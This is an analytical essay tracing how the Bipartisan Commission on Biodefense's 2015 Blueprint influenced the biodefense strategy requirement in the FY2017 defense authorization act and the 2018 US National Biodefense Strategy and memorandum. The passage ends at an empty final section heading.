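# How the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense influenced the 2018 US National Biodefense Strategy

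## The Commission and the strategy it proposed in 2015

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private panel of former senior US officials that assesses US defenses against biological threats and presses the government to improve them. Biodefense here means preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from biological harm, whether from an attack, a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak. In October 2015 the Commission published its first report, with 33 recommendations, the third of which was to create a single national biodefense strategy. Congress ordered the executive branch to write one in December 2016, and the Trump administration released it in September 2018. The Commission says the release fulfilled one of its top recommendations. Whether it deserves the credit depends first on what it proposed and how much of that was new.

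### Origins, members and money

The Commission formed in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense and took its present name on September 17, 2019, a year after the strategy came out. In the press release *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense is now the Bipartisan Commission* (2019), its executive director, Asha George, said that members worked under a "self-imposed mandate" and with the urgency of a congressional commission. The newer name can mislead, because neither Congress nor the President had asked for the study. The members said so in the preface to their first report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), hereafter the Blueprint. They also worked without classified briefings.

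The Commission's members were prominent enough that officials would return their calls. The co-chairs were Joseph Lieberman, who had chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security. The other members were Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader and a target of the 2001 anthrax letters; Donna Shalala, a former Secretary of Health and Human Services; James Greenwood, a former congressman who ran the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade body; and Kenneth Wainstein, Homeland Security Advisor in the last year of George W. Bush's presidency. Several of them had helped build the system they were now criticizing, and in the preface the members accept a share of the blame. Shalala sent the White House its first biodefense policy official in 1998. Ridge set up a biodefense office there in 2002, and a photograph from HHS (2004) shows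 him helping to announce the presidential directive that the Commission later judged out of date.

The idea for the panel came from Robert Kadlec, who had run biodefense policy in the Bush White House. He was its founding staff director but left for a senior staff post on the Senate Intelligence Committee before the report was finished. Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, housed the panel administratively and provided its meeting rooms, and a terrorism studies center at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies co-hosted it.

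The panel's funding is unusually well documented because of one donor, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker interested in global catastrophic risks. By February 2015 the panel had raised only about $125,000, and its staff had warned that they might have to suspend work. All of the early funding came from the biodefense industry. In April 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $300,000 toward a total budget of about $570,000. The budget included $196,000 for honoraria, at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event, and $104,000 for public relations firms, so publicity was part of the plan from the start. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.3 million in August 2016, $500,000 in early 2017, and about $2.6 million over two years in a 2018 grant.

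The Blueprint lists sixteen sponsors at the back, including Greenwood's trade association and three companies that sell vaccines or drugs for government stockpiles: Emergent BioSolutions, SIGA Technologies and Bavarian Nordic. Their sponsorship is a reason for caution about the recommendations for more money and better incentives for medical countermeasures. It is less of a concern for the call for a strategy, from which no company stood to gain much directly.

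### The problem as the Commission saw it

The panel held four day-long meetings between December 2014 and April 2015 and interviewed officials and experts. It concluded that biodefense had no central leader, no comprehensive strategic plan and no budget that covered all of it.

The United States already had many biodefense policies, but nobody had reconciled them. A one-page table of examples in the Blueprint lists ten presidential directives going back to 1969, nine statutes, "a multitude" of appropriations laws and five international agreements or initiatives. Separate federal plans covered pandemic influenza, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Each of these documents gave somebody a task. As many as a dozen departments and agencies took part. More than fifty political appointees were responsible for part of the mission and, according to the Commission, mostly worked without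 knowing what the others were doing.

Wainstein and Gerald Parker, an ex officio member who had commanded the Army's infectious disease laboratory, later gave Congress an example. In 2014 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the civilian agency that pays for countermeasures, announced that it would fund Ebola vaccines. The news surprised the Department of Defense, which had been working on Ebola vaccines for some time and did not know the civilian side wanted one.

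The Commission put annual spending at about $6 billion, and the total from fiscal 2001 through 2014 at nearly $80 billion. Neither figure comes from government accounts. Lieberman told senators on the day of the report's release that the panel had gone to analysts at the University of Pittsburgh for the annual number because the federal budget has no line for it. His remarks are in *Assessing the State of Our Nation's Biodefense* (2016), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's printed record of the hearing. The estimates are also uncertain because the White House budget office, the appropriations committees and outside analysts define biodefense differently and reach different totals. Only about a tenth of the $80 billion went to programs for biodefense alone, and most went to programs that also address other hazards.

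The panel's members were mainly concerned that, without a plan to measure spending against, nobody could tell whether $6 billion was too much or too little. Parker told a House subcommittee that the panel was not recommending a larger budget, though several of its 33 recommendations do ask for fuller funding of particular programs. Spending on biodefense and public health preparedness had already reached $5.2 billion in fiscal 2004, 17 times the 2001 level, according to CIDRAP News' *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more* (2004).

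Two existing documents could have been considered such a plan. The older was Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), which President Bush approved in April 2004. Its public version is the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004). The directive divided biodefense into four "pillars": threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. The Commission organized its four meetings around those pillars, and Ridge called the directive the foundation of the report. But the directive was more than ten years old, and many programs and policies had been added since. Bush had also issued a companion directive on agriculture and food, and the two remained separate. HSPD-10 concentrated on biological weapons, while the Commission wanted much more emphasis on animal health and work abroad.

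The newer candidate was the National Strategy for Countering Biological Threats, which the Obama administration issued in 2009. The Commission objected that its contents were narrower than its title suggested, since it mostly supported a subset of the HSPD-10 missions, largely through international efforts. The Commission also criticized the operational plans beneath both documents because many of the planners had modeled natural outbreaks, although a weaponized pathogen can differ in incubation and severity.

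People had wanted a national biodefense strategy long before 2015. The Center for Counterproliferation Research published *Toward a National Biodefense Strategy* in 2003. In 2007 Congress created a White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, who was to write a comprehensive strategy against their spread and their use by terrorists. Bush never filled the post. Obama's first appointee focused far more on nuclear weapons than on disease, and the post was vacant by the time of the Blueprint. The Commission's contribution must therefore lie in the details of the strategy it proposed, not in the idea of having one.

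### Recommendation 3 and its six action items

In Recommendation 3, the Commission asked the government to "develop, implement, and update a comprehensive national biodefense strategy." The strategy was to define how the whole executive branch would be organized for biodefense, along with its requirements and the resources needed to meet them. Of the recommendation's six action items, lettered a to f, the first three prepare for the fourth.

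Under item 3a, the National Security Council would collect every existing policy, law and treaty that assigns a responsibility for defense against biological threats. The Commission defined these as threats introduced deliberately, accidentally or naturally, a much broader scope than HSPD-10's concern with weapons.

Under item 3b, the Council and other White House offices would go through the collected documents and list each requirement and responsibility. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, for instance, could look for gaps in capability that new technology might close.

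Under item 3c, the Office of Management and Budget would determine how much funding each requirement on the list had received, audit performance, and assess whether the requirement still made sense. If it did not, the office would offer options for refining, moving or dropping it. This is probably the most painful of the six steps, since it could lead to programs being proposed for elimination.

Using all this, the Vice President would write the strategy and an implementation plan (item 3d). Departments would be accountable for their assigned parts of the plan, and Congress would receive a progress report every year. At the Senate hearing, Ridge guessed that the strategy would take another year or two to develop.

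Item 3e gives a role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Once the strategy existed, Congress would direct GAO to compare available resources with the strategy's requirements and to estimate the resources needed for small, medium and large biological events.

Item 3f would have the National Security Council, under the Vice President's management, review all the relevant departments every four years and send Congress a report and an updated strategy. The four-year interval also had a precedent in HSPD-10, which told the Department of Homeland Security to carry out a "net assessment" of the country's biodefenses every four years, according to California Healthline's *Bush Administration Releases Unclassified Version of Bioterrorism Preparedness Directive*. The Commission's proposal would have moved the review from that department to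 the White House and required it to produce an updated strategy.

Recommendation 3 is nearly all procedure. It specifies who should gather what, who should write, who should check and how often, but leaves the goals of the strategy almost entirely open. Other recommendations supply some content, such as a larger role for animal health, but in a list of suggested hearings at the back of the Blueprint, the Commission asks Congress what elements a unified strategy should have. Any influence the Commission had on a later strategy would therefore show mainly in its form: the breadth of the definition, the implementation plan, the link to budgets and the cycle of review.

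### The rest of the design

The Commission meant the strategy to work alongside its other recommendations. Recommendation 1 would put the Vice President in charge of biodefense, with power to review agencies' biodefense budgets and, together with the budget office, to direct what the agencies submit. Recommendation 2 would create a Biodefense Coordination Council at the White House under the Vice President. Its members would include deputy secretaries from the departments, a governor, a mayor, a tribal leader and people from industry. The strategy would set each department's deliverables, and the council would check progress on them.

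Recommendation 4 is the unified budget. Each year, every agency would list its biodefense programs and mark which ones support a requirement in the strategy. The Vice President and the budget office would use the lists to find gaps and overlaps, and agencies would have to fit their next budget requests to the strategy. Programs that needed multiyear funding would get it.

This last part was the least worked out. When Ron Johnson, the Senate committee's chairman, asked whether the funds would move into the White House and then back out to the departments, Lieberman admitted that the panel "did not dig down on that." Ridge described a milder version, in which departments would draw up their budgets as usual and the Vice President would compare the requests with the strategy and resolve any mismatches before the President's budget went to Congress.

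### Why the Vice President

The members knew that putting a Vice President in charge of one policy area was an odd proposal. Representative Pete Aguilar of California asked about it at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on February 3, 2016 (*Outside Views on Biodefense for the Department of Defense*, 2016). Parker replied that the panel had looked at several models. One was to bring back the special adviser for biodefense who had served earlier presidents, and the panel heard from three former holders of that job. Another was a "czar", the informal name for an official whom a president appoints to manage a single urgent problem. Parker said the discussion kept returning to the need for someone who had the President's ear, could make hard decisions and affect the budget, and could also speak for states and localities. The panel "backed into" the Vice President from those requirements,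 he said.

Wainstein saw drawbacks in the alternatives. A department head would have difficulty coordinating other department heads because they are formally equals. A member of the White House staff would not have that problem but would lack influence. Wainstein cited Kadlec, who held such a job while Wainstein was Homeland Security Advisor and was "very effective", but probably not effective enough to finish the task. Wainstein argued that building something new across many agencies had worked after September 11 because the President drove it personally.

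The Blueprint is more explicit about czars. A czar often lacks the power to change much unless the position has a permanent basis, and each czar oversees only one part of policy. The government had already had separate czars for bird flu, Ebola and terrorism.

Ridge told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that, as an assistant to the President, he had asked much of the Cabinet to give up parts of their agencies for a new border agency. All but one told him that better communication would be enough. Some months later, the same people met with the President present, heard that there would be a Department of Homeland Security, and supported it unanimously.

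The story supports the case for presidential backing better than the case for the Vice President. A Vice President has only as much authority as the President gives, so the Commission's claim that the office would carry enough "regardless of personalities or party in power" looks too strong. Lieberman conceded that a future Vice President might resent becoming a "Super Czar". Nobody had yet asked Joe Biden, the Vice President at the time, for his view, and his office received the report the afternoon before its release. When asked for a fallback, Lieberman suggested somebody in the White House "like the czar", which was close to the arrangement the panel had just rejected.

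After reviewing the law, the panel also concluded that Congress probably could not require a Vice President to take the job, so Recommendation 1 amounted to an appeal to the President. But Congress can order the executive branch to produce a written strategy, and it did so fourteen months after the Blueprint.

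## From recommendation to law: the defense authorization acts

Congress ordered the strategy in section 1086 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2017, which became law on December 23, 2016. The NDAA sets defense policy, and because Congress passes one every year, members often use it to carry provisions that might never get a vote of their own. The text of section 1086 existed by mid-April 2016, less than six months after the Blueprint came out, so only what happened before then could have shaped its wording.

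### Hearings and meetings before the draft

The Commission's members spent much of that time testifying. Lieberman and Ridge appeared before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on October 28, 2015, the day they released the Blueprint. Ridge asked the senators not to let it go unused, and Ron Johnson, the chairman, assured them that the committee would advocate for the recommendations, according to CIDRAP's *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015). Lieberman and Ridge testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security on November 3.

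They also took the proposal to Vice President Biden, whom they wanted in charge. They met with him on December 16, 2015, according to a Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019) publicity document. Johnson and Tom Carper, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, joined them. Staff from Biden's office and the National Security Council held a follow-up meeting with the Commission's staff on January 27, 2016.

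Much of this chronology comes from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's web page about its impact, which lists the January meeting but no commitment from Biden. The page is useful for dates, but it tends to credit the panel with too much. It counts fiscal 2016 funding for animal health laboratories as an effect of the Blueprint, although Congress settled that year's budget within two months of the release. It also credits the launch press conference with 129,462,196 "media impressions."

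It also claims that the Blueprint inspired a series of House Homeland Security subcommittee hearings and roundtables in February 2016, and this claim has some outside support. In a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, a member opens by citing the Blueprint on the weaknesses of BioWatch, the Department of Homeland Security's system for detecting airborne pathogens, and then quotes Ridge on them. Shalala and Greenwood presented the Commission's views to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on February 12 (Shalala, 2016, *Statement for the Record*).

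The most important hearing for section 1086 took place on February 3, before the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Its chairman, Joe Wilson of South Carolina, called the hearing to go through the Blueprint. He said the findings would be "important aspects of our review" of the Defense Department's biodefense work for fiscal 2017, the year the next NDAA would cover. Wainstein then asked for a coordination council, with the Vice President in charge of biodefense. The Vice President and the council would first write a comprehensive strategy to replace the "current piecemeal strategies, directives, and policies." Parker added that the military's biodefense doctrine should follow from that strategy.

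Wainstein addressed that request to the White House. According to the House Armed Services Committee's record, he wanted more frequent and more intense oversight from Congress. Making the strategy a legal requirement went beyond what he asked of the subcommittee that day.

### The House draft of April 2016

On April 21 the same subcommittee took up its part of the NDAA, which required a national biodefense strategy. The draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 4909—FY17 National Defense Authorization Bill*, gave four cabinet secretaries 275 days to produce the strategy and an implementation plan.

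The strategy pages are time-stamped April 14, ten weeks after Wainstein's testimony. Work on them probably began earlier, since their file number is lower than that of an unrelated provision stamped March 23. Johnson's committee also questioned agency officials about biodefense on April 14, in a hearing printed as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Federal Perspective on the State of Our Nation's Biodefense* (2017), but that was probably too late to have prompted the House text.

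The sequence suggests that the Commission prompted the provision, but the draft does not confirm it. The summary at the front gives no source for the strategy requirement, although it attributes a neighboring provision on laboratory safety to an Army investigation of Dugway Proving Ground, the Utah site that had shipped live anthrax by mistake. Dugway could explain why the subcommittee was interested in biological threats that spring, but a shipping error at one military laboratory does not readily explain a strategy that includes the Secretary of Agriculture.

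The House passed its bill on May 18 (Congressional Research Service, 2016), and the Senate passed a separate NDAA on June 14 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2017 National Defense Authorization Act*). Negotiators from the two chambers filed a combined version on November 30. The strategy provision did not change during this process. The text in the U.S. Code's *National biodefense strategy* (2024) matches the April draft word for word, except for one date that Congress changed in 2019 and the enactment date, which the code's editors filled in.

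Congress kept even an apparent mistake in the draft. The draft's summary describes yearly briefings to "the appropriate congressional committees," a term the provision defines to include committees of both chambers. But the provision names only four House committees to receive the briefings.

### Senator Johnson's bill

Johnson kept his promise to advocate for the recommendations, but with a different text. On May 23, 2016, five days after the House passed its NDAA, he introduced S. 2967, the National Biodefense Strategy Act. His committee approved it with amendments two days later.

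S. 2967 followed the Commission's design more openly than the House provision did. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *S. 2967, National Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016* (2016), the bill would have required the President to set up a "Biodefense Coordination Council" to develop the strategy. The Commission had chosen that name in Recommendation 2. The President would also have had to report to Congress every 180 days until the strategy was finished and update it at least every five years. The strategy would have covered the same four areas as the pillars of Bush's 2004 directive. The summary on ProPublica's *National Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016* (2016) page lists them as threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery.

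The Commission endorsed the bill on the day the committee approved it, in a Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2016) statement that linked the bill to Recommendations 2 and 3. In the statement, Lieberman said the bill would make the administration "harmonize a trove of directives and policies." He was especially worried that human biodefense and agricultural defense had separate presidential directives, and he cited Zika, which probably has an animal reservoir, as a reason to join them. Ridge counted at least 25 major directives, laws and international agreements on biodefense, called that a very conservative estimate, and urged the full Senate to take up the bill.

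The full Senate never passed the bill. The committee filed its written report, number 114-306, on August 30, and the catalogue entry for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016* (2016) confirms that date. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar the same day, and ProPublica lists no later action.

Wikipedia's article on the Commission, which carries a warning about possible paid editing, quotes the committee's report as saying that the bill codified the panel's recommendations. The council's name makes that description believable. The article's claim that the bill was attached to the NDAA in September 2016 is more doubtful, because both chambers had passed their versions by then and the House version had contained a strategy requirement since the spring. The September date may come from the Congressional Record's *Biological Weapons*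 index, which lists the filing of the committee's report under September 6. Johnson's bill did not supply the requirement's wording, but it may have helped the House provision survive the negotiations by showing that senators wanted a strategy too.

### What section 1086 requires

Subsection (a) makes the Secretaries of Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Agriculture jointly responsible for a national biodefense strategy and an implementation plan. They must review the strategy every two years and revise it "as appropriate."

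Subsection (b) lists what the two documents must contain, starting with an inventory and assessment of all existing strategies, plans, policies, laws and agreements between agencies. The secretaries must also describe the threats (biological warfare, bioterrorism, natural disease and accidental exposure), the programs already in place, the capabilities the strategy needs, and each agency's part in sharing information, giving warning and protecting against outbreaks. They may add anything else they find necessary.

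Two further items call for the secretaries' recommendations on improving "capabilities, authorities, and command structures" and on formalizing coordination between agencies. The Commission had already proposed putting the Vice President in charge, with a council under him, to address both. Congress instead left both questions to four department heads, who would have had to recommend placing someone above themselves to reach the same answer.

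Subsection (c) gave the secretaries 275 days from enactment, until September 24, 2017, to submit the strategy to ten committees of Congress. They missed the deadline. The strategy had to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Subsection (d) requires the yearly briefings, originally from March 2017 to March 2019. Subsection (e) gives GAO 180 days after receiving the strategy to review it, and subsection (f) defines the committees. The section provides no money and sets no penalty for lateness.

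| | The Blueprint (2015) | S. 2967 (2016) | Section 1086 (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The Vice President | The President | Four secretaries, jointly |
| Coordinating body | Biodefense Coordination Council | Biodefense Coordination Council | None |
| Review or update | Every four years | At least every five years | Every two years |
| Progress reports to Congress | Written, every year | Every 180 days until the strategy is complete | Yearly briefings to four House committees |

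Section 1086 departs most from the Blueprint in who it makes responsible. Wainstein had told this subcommittee that department heads struggle to coordinate one another because they are equals, yet the section gives the job to four of them without naming a lead. The Commission's legal review partly explains this, since it found that Congress probably could not assign the task to a Vice President. But S. 2967 shows that Congress could have assigned it to the President, who could have delegated it to the Vice President. A simpler explanation is that each of the four departments has its own House oversight committee, and those four committees get the briefings.

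The law also leaves out the audit of spending that item 3c of the Blueprint assigned to the White House budget office. The secretaries must assess "programs," which could include their cost, but the law does not require them to give a figure. GAO must review resources but can only report on them, and its task no longer includes the Blueprint's estimates for small, medium and large biological events. The law omits the unified budget of Recommendation 4 as well.

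The law is stricter on paper than the Commission's proposal about the timing of reviews, requiring them every two years instead of every four. The briefings are weaker than the reports they replaced, because they need not produce a public document and the requirement to hold them had an end date.

### Wording that section 1086 shares with the Blueprint

Much of what the law retained from Recommendation 3 is general enough that several people could have thought of it independently, but two pieces of wording are more specific.

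The inventory in subsection (b) has to cover "prevention, deterrence, preparedness, detection, response, attribution, recovery, and mitigation," which is nearly the same list as in the Blueprint. Wainstein used six of these eight terms, in the same order, at the February hearing, where he said the recommendations would help the country "prevent, deter, detect, respond to, recover from, and mitigate" biological threats.

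However, lists like this are common in homeland security documents. A 2011 presidential directive on national preparedness, for instance, uses prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. An experienced drafter could have compiled the eight terms without the Blueprint, although deterrence and attribution appear less often in such lists.

The other match, in GAO's instructions, is harder to explain away. Subsection (e) tells GAO to analyze "gaps and resources mapped against the requirements of the National Biodefense Strategy," and item 3e of the Blueprint describes the job in very similar words. The phrase is unlikely to come from an older document, because it refers to the requirements of a strategy that did not yet exist. The capital letters also suggest that somebody copied the clause from another text, since the drafters wrote "national biodefense strategy" in lower case,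 or just "the strategy," everywhere else in the body of the provision. The Commission capitalized the name in its own statements.

The drafters very likely used the Blueprint when they wrote the provision, although the evidence doesn't identify who wrote it. The subcommittee had held a hearing on the Blueprint, its chairman had said he would use the findings for the fiscal 2017 review, and ten weeks later the subcommittee's draft included a requirement with the Blueprint's phrasing.

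A supportive opinion article in The Hill, *Congress needs to act now to prevent another biodisaster like anthrax, Zika* (2017), said that a clause "tucked among the nearly 1,000 pages" of the NDAA implemented a major recommendation of the Commission. That is fair in that the clause required a strategy and a plan, but the article leaves out the changes in leadership and budgeting that the Commission had considered essential.

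### Others who wanted a strategy

Other bodies also told Congress that biodefense lacked direction, and GAO had done so the longest. In 2016 testimony, GAO called the biodefense enterprise fragmented and said it had no strategic oversight to promote efficiency and accountability. The testimony drew on work going back to December 2009, nearly five years before the Commission formed. Committees that read GAO's reports could learn about the fragmentation without the Commission.

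By 2016, though, the two bodies' views were no longer entirely separate. GAO had reviewed the Blueprint for updates and cited it, while noting that it had not independently assessed all of the Commission's conclusions or methods. Members of Congress had a long-standing account of the problem from their own auditors and a recent, detailed plan for fixing it from the Commission.

Earlier commissions had also helped by drawing attention to the threat of biological attack. The best known was a commission on weapons of mass destruction, created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. It warned in 2008 that terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one, and in 2010 it gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. Talent later spoke to the Commission as one of its experts. At the February hearing,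 Wainstein acknowledged that "a number of different commissions and panels" had already described the threat.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside scientists, took up the question later. Slides from PCAST's meeting on July 12, 2016, recommend a new body to plan, coordinate and oversee biodefense across the intelligence agencies and four departments (White House, 2016). The White House homeland security adviser, the White House science adviser and the chair of the Domestic Policy Council would lead it together.

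PCAST cannot have influenced the House draft, which was already three months old when PCAST gave its advice. But PCAST named the same four departments as section 1086, which weakens the case that Agriculture's inclusion shows the Commission's influence, because anyone thinking broadly about biodefense in 2016 might have picked those four. Like the Commission, PCAST wanted someone in the White House to lead, but it chose the kind of official the Commission thought too weak. Of these plans, only the House provision left the work to the departments themselves.

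All this advocacy makes it plausible that Congress would have asked for some kind of strategy eventually, but it explains much less about why Congress asked in the spring of 2016, through this subcommittee and in these words.

At the end of 2016, a year after the Blueprint, the Commission (then called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense) published a progress report titled *Biodefense Indicators*. It describes progress as limited and urges the incoming administration and the new Congress to put leadership in place quickly.

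### Extending the briefings

Congress has changed section 1086 once. The required briefings were originally to end on March 1, 2019. Because the strategy did not come out until September 2018, only one briefing would have followed its release. The NDAA for fiscal year 2020, which became law on December 20, 2019, moved the end date to March 1, 2025. It changed nothing else, so the briefings still go only to the House and the four secretaries still share the responsibility.

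A 2026 bill would extend the briefings again. Senators Tim Kaine (D-Virginia) and Ted Budd (R-North Carolina) introduced the U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), S. 4363, on April 21, more than a year after the last required briefing. It would also require analysis and recommendations on the risks of engineering biology, the deliberate design or modification of living things. The Senate referred the bill that day to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which had approved Johnson's bill ten years earlier. As of that month, the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *S 4363* (2026) page showed no vote on it.

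## The 2018 strategy and memorandum compared with the proposal

The four secretaries had until September 24, 2017, to give Congress the strategy. The Trump administration released it on September 18, 2018, 359 days late. Congress probably received it at about the same time. Section 1086 gave GAO 180 days from the formal submission to review it, and according to GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), GAO briefed the committees on March 14, 2019, 177 days after the public release. The work took almost 21 months from the law's enactment, within the year or two that Ridge had guessed in 2015.

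### Pressing for the release

In February 2018, when the strategy was about five months overdue, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *Budget Reform for Biodefense*, a report on how to fund the strategy. The Commission had found biodefense activities in 15 departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution. Each negotiated its own budget with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which gave Congress no analysis of the total biodefense budget.

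The report repeated the Commission's call for the Vice President to lead and for a Biodefense Coordination Council. It also proposed that a deputy assistant to the President handle biodefense from day to day, and that OMB compare every agency's budget request with the strategy and then send Congress one integrated biodefense request with a five-year spending plan. As a precedent, the Commission cited a 1984 law that required OMB to treat all the agencies' requests for Arctic research as one. The Commission asked for at least $2 billion for the Public Health Emergency Fund, which then held about $57,000.

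In a February 28 opinion article for The Hill, Lieberman and Ridge asked the President to release the strategy soon and to make the next budget request conform to it, according to *Trump Administration Should Release National Biodefense Strategy, Ensure Budget Priorities In Alignment*, a summary by the health policy organization KFF.

That spring the Commission sent two letters about medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The first, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *Medical Countermeasure Reform* (2018), went to the leaders of the House and Senate health committees on May 4. The second went on May 15 to Robert Kadlec, the Commission's founding staff director, who was now Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

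*The State of U.S. Public Health Biopreparedness* (2019), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a June 15 hearing, includes the letter to Kadlec as the Commission's "statement." The Commission used only one sentence of the six-page letter to request something from the coming strategy. It wanted the strategy to ease the transfer of projects between agencies, because a project that succeeded at the National Institutes of Health had to compete again for advanced development money. At the hearing, Diana DeGette of Colorado, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, urged her colleagues to revisit the Commission's 2015 findings.

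The letter came out of two roundtables. Officials from the White House, HHS and the Departments of Defense and Agriculture attended the second, so the Commission was in direct contact with the administration before the release. It is hard to tell whether any of this sped up the strategy.

### Goals and scope of the strategy

The National Biodefense Strategy has five goals. The first is awareness of risk, through intelligence, forecasting and disease surveillance. The second is prevention, which includes vaccination, laboratory safety and keeping biological weapons away from states and terrorists. The third is preparedness, which has nine of the strategy's 23 objectives, including medical countermeasures, public health infrastructure and decontamination. The last two are rapid response and recovery.

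The strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats that could do significant harm to people, animals, plants or the environment. The Commission had proposed the same scope three years earlier, and Congress had since required it. In a White House statement, Trump called this coverage "a first for the United States Government." That is fair if it means a single government-wide strategy, since the 2004 directive, HSPD-10, had concentrated on weapons.

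The strategy's goals are weak evidence of influence. GAO shows that they build on the four pillars of HSPD-10, and the Commission had also organized its meetings around those pillars. Two groups starting from the same directive would probably choose similar headings.

The implementation plan, in an annex, lists more than 240 activities. It covers many subjects from the Commission's other recommendations, but often without the specific remedy the Commission proposed. The Commission wanted the government to replace the detectors in BioWatch, the system for detecting airborne pathogens. The plan's passage on environmental detection calls for improved systems but does not mention BioWatch. The Commission also wanted a formal national process for deciding who was responsible for a biological attack, and the plan calls for forensic work to support attribution.

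The plan was also unfinished. The presidential memorandum issued with the strategy gave officials 120 days to propose metrics, milestones and each agency's responsibilities. The administration had published its list of activities before deciding who would be responsible for them, although a main purpose of the Commission's item 3d was accountability for assigned parts of the plan.

### The memorandum's yearly cycle

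The memorandum, published by the White House as *Support for National Biodefense*, assigns the lead on policy to the President's national security adviser and the lead on implementation to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Secretary also chairs a new Biodefense Steering Committee, whose other members are the Secretaries of State, Defense, Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

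The health secretary had 90 days to set up a Biodefense Coordination Team inside HHS, with staff on loan from other agencies where possible. The yearly cycle was to start after that.

First, within 30 days of the team's formation, the secretary writes to the heads of at least 17 departments and agencies to ask how their programs contribute to the strategy. The secretary repeats the request every year, on a schedule that fits the budget process.

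Each agency then has 60 days to reply with a "Biodefense Memorandum." The agency lists its relevant programs, quantifies its biodefense resources "to the extent feasible," judges how well the strategy's goals are being met, and names any obstacles. It may leave out specific intelligence activities, military plans and criminal investigations. OMB and the National Security Council staff receive copies.

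The team uses the replies to write an assessment of gaps, shortfalls and redundancies. The assessment also considers how agencies could use their existing money better and what they could do with more. The first assessment was due 180 days after the team's formation. The request and the replies could take up 90 of those days, so the team might have only three months for the analysis. The Steering Committee has to approve the assessment, and a public report follows within 90 days.

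Next, the agency heads and the national security adviser write joint guidance on priorities. Agencies must consider this guidance when they prepare their budget requests. In the requests, they identify the programs that support the strategy and the funding for each. They also send OMB and the National Security Council staff a separate memorandum responding to the guidance.

An agency could apparently depart from the guidance and still meet all of the President's requirements, as long as it read the guidance and explained its choice. Agencies also had to keep their plans within OMB's budget limits, so the cycle could shift money between programs but included no commitment of new money. The strategy describes itself as "not a budget document."

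### The comparison, item by item

The table sets the 2018 documents against the first four recommendations of the Blueprint.

| Blueprint item | Strategy and memorandum (2018) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Vice President in charge | The Vice President is an addressee with no assigned duty | Left out |
| 1b. Vice President can direct agencies' budget requests | Nobody receives this power | Left out |
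| 2a. White House council of deputy secretaries from all relevant agencies | Steering Committee of eight agency heads; others join by invitation | Changed |
| 2b. State, local, tribal and industry members | No outside members; the committee may set up ways to consult them | Left out |
| 2c. Consensus, with deliverables for each agency | Committee seeks consensus; agency heads hold their own agencies accountable | Changed |
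| 3. One strategy for natural, accidental and deliberate threats | Same scope | Adopted |
| 3a, 3b. Collect all policies and list their requirements | Some earlier policies cited, but no full inventory | Changed |
| 3c. OMB reviews past spending before the strategy | Agencies report resources each year, after the strategy | Changed |
| 3d. Vice President writes strategy and plan; yearly report to Congress | Four departments lead the drafting; yearly public report | Changed |
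| 3e. GAO analyzes gaps in resources | Already required by section 1086 | Adopted by Congress |
| 3f. Review every four years | Review every two years, as section 1086 requires | Changed |
| 4a. Yearly request for data, run by OMB | Yearly request, sent by the health secretary | Changed |
| 4b. Vice President and OMB look for gaps and overlaps | Coordination Team does so, in consultation with OMB | Changed |
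| 4c. Budget requests must follow OMB guidance based on the strategy | Agencies must consider and respond to joint guidance | Changed |
| 4d. Multiyear funding | No provision | Left out |

The administration adopted most of the Commission's proposed process but rejected its chain of command. For almost every entry marked "changed" under Recommendations 3 and 4, the administration kept the task but assigned it to someone with less authority than the Vice President. The cycle also ends at OMB, so Congress still doesn't receive the unified biodefense budget that Recommendation 4 was meant to produce.

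The Commission had specifically argued against choosing HHS. The Blueprint notes that in 1977 President Carter assigned the department's predecessor to lead work on a national strategy for pandemic influenza. The department never produced one, and the White House finally did in 2005. In 2006 Congress assigned Kadlec's future office to coordinate preparedness and response across agencies, but Obama still picked an outside coordinator for Ebola in 2014. Homeland Security had done no better as leader during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the White House had to take over.

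The memorandum addresses part of this objection by letting the Steering Committee refer disputes to the National Security Council. It also allows the national security adviser to name a different chair, but only with the approval of every member, presumably including the current chair.

The memorandum only partly consolidated the earlier directives. It replaced HSPD-10 and Obama's 2009 directive, both of which the Commission had found inadequate, but kept the separate directive on agriculture and food, one of Lieberman's complaints. Agencies were to carry out that directive consistently with the new strategy.

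### Explaining the resemblance

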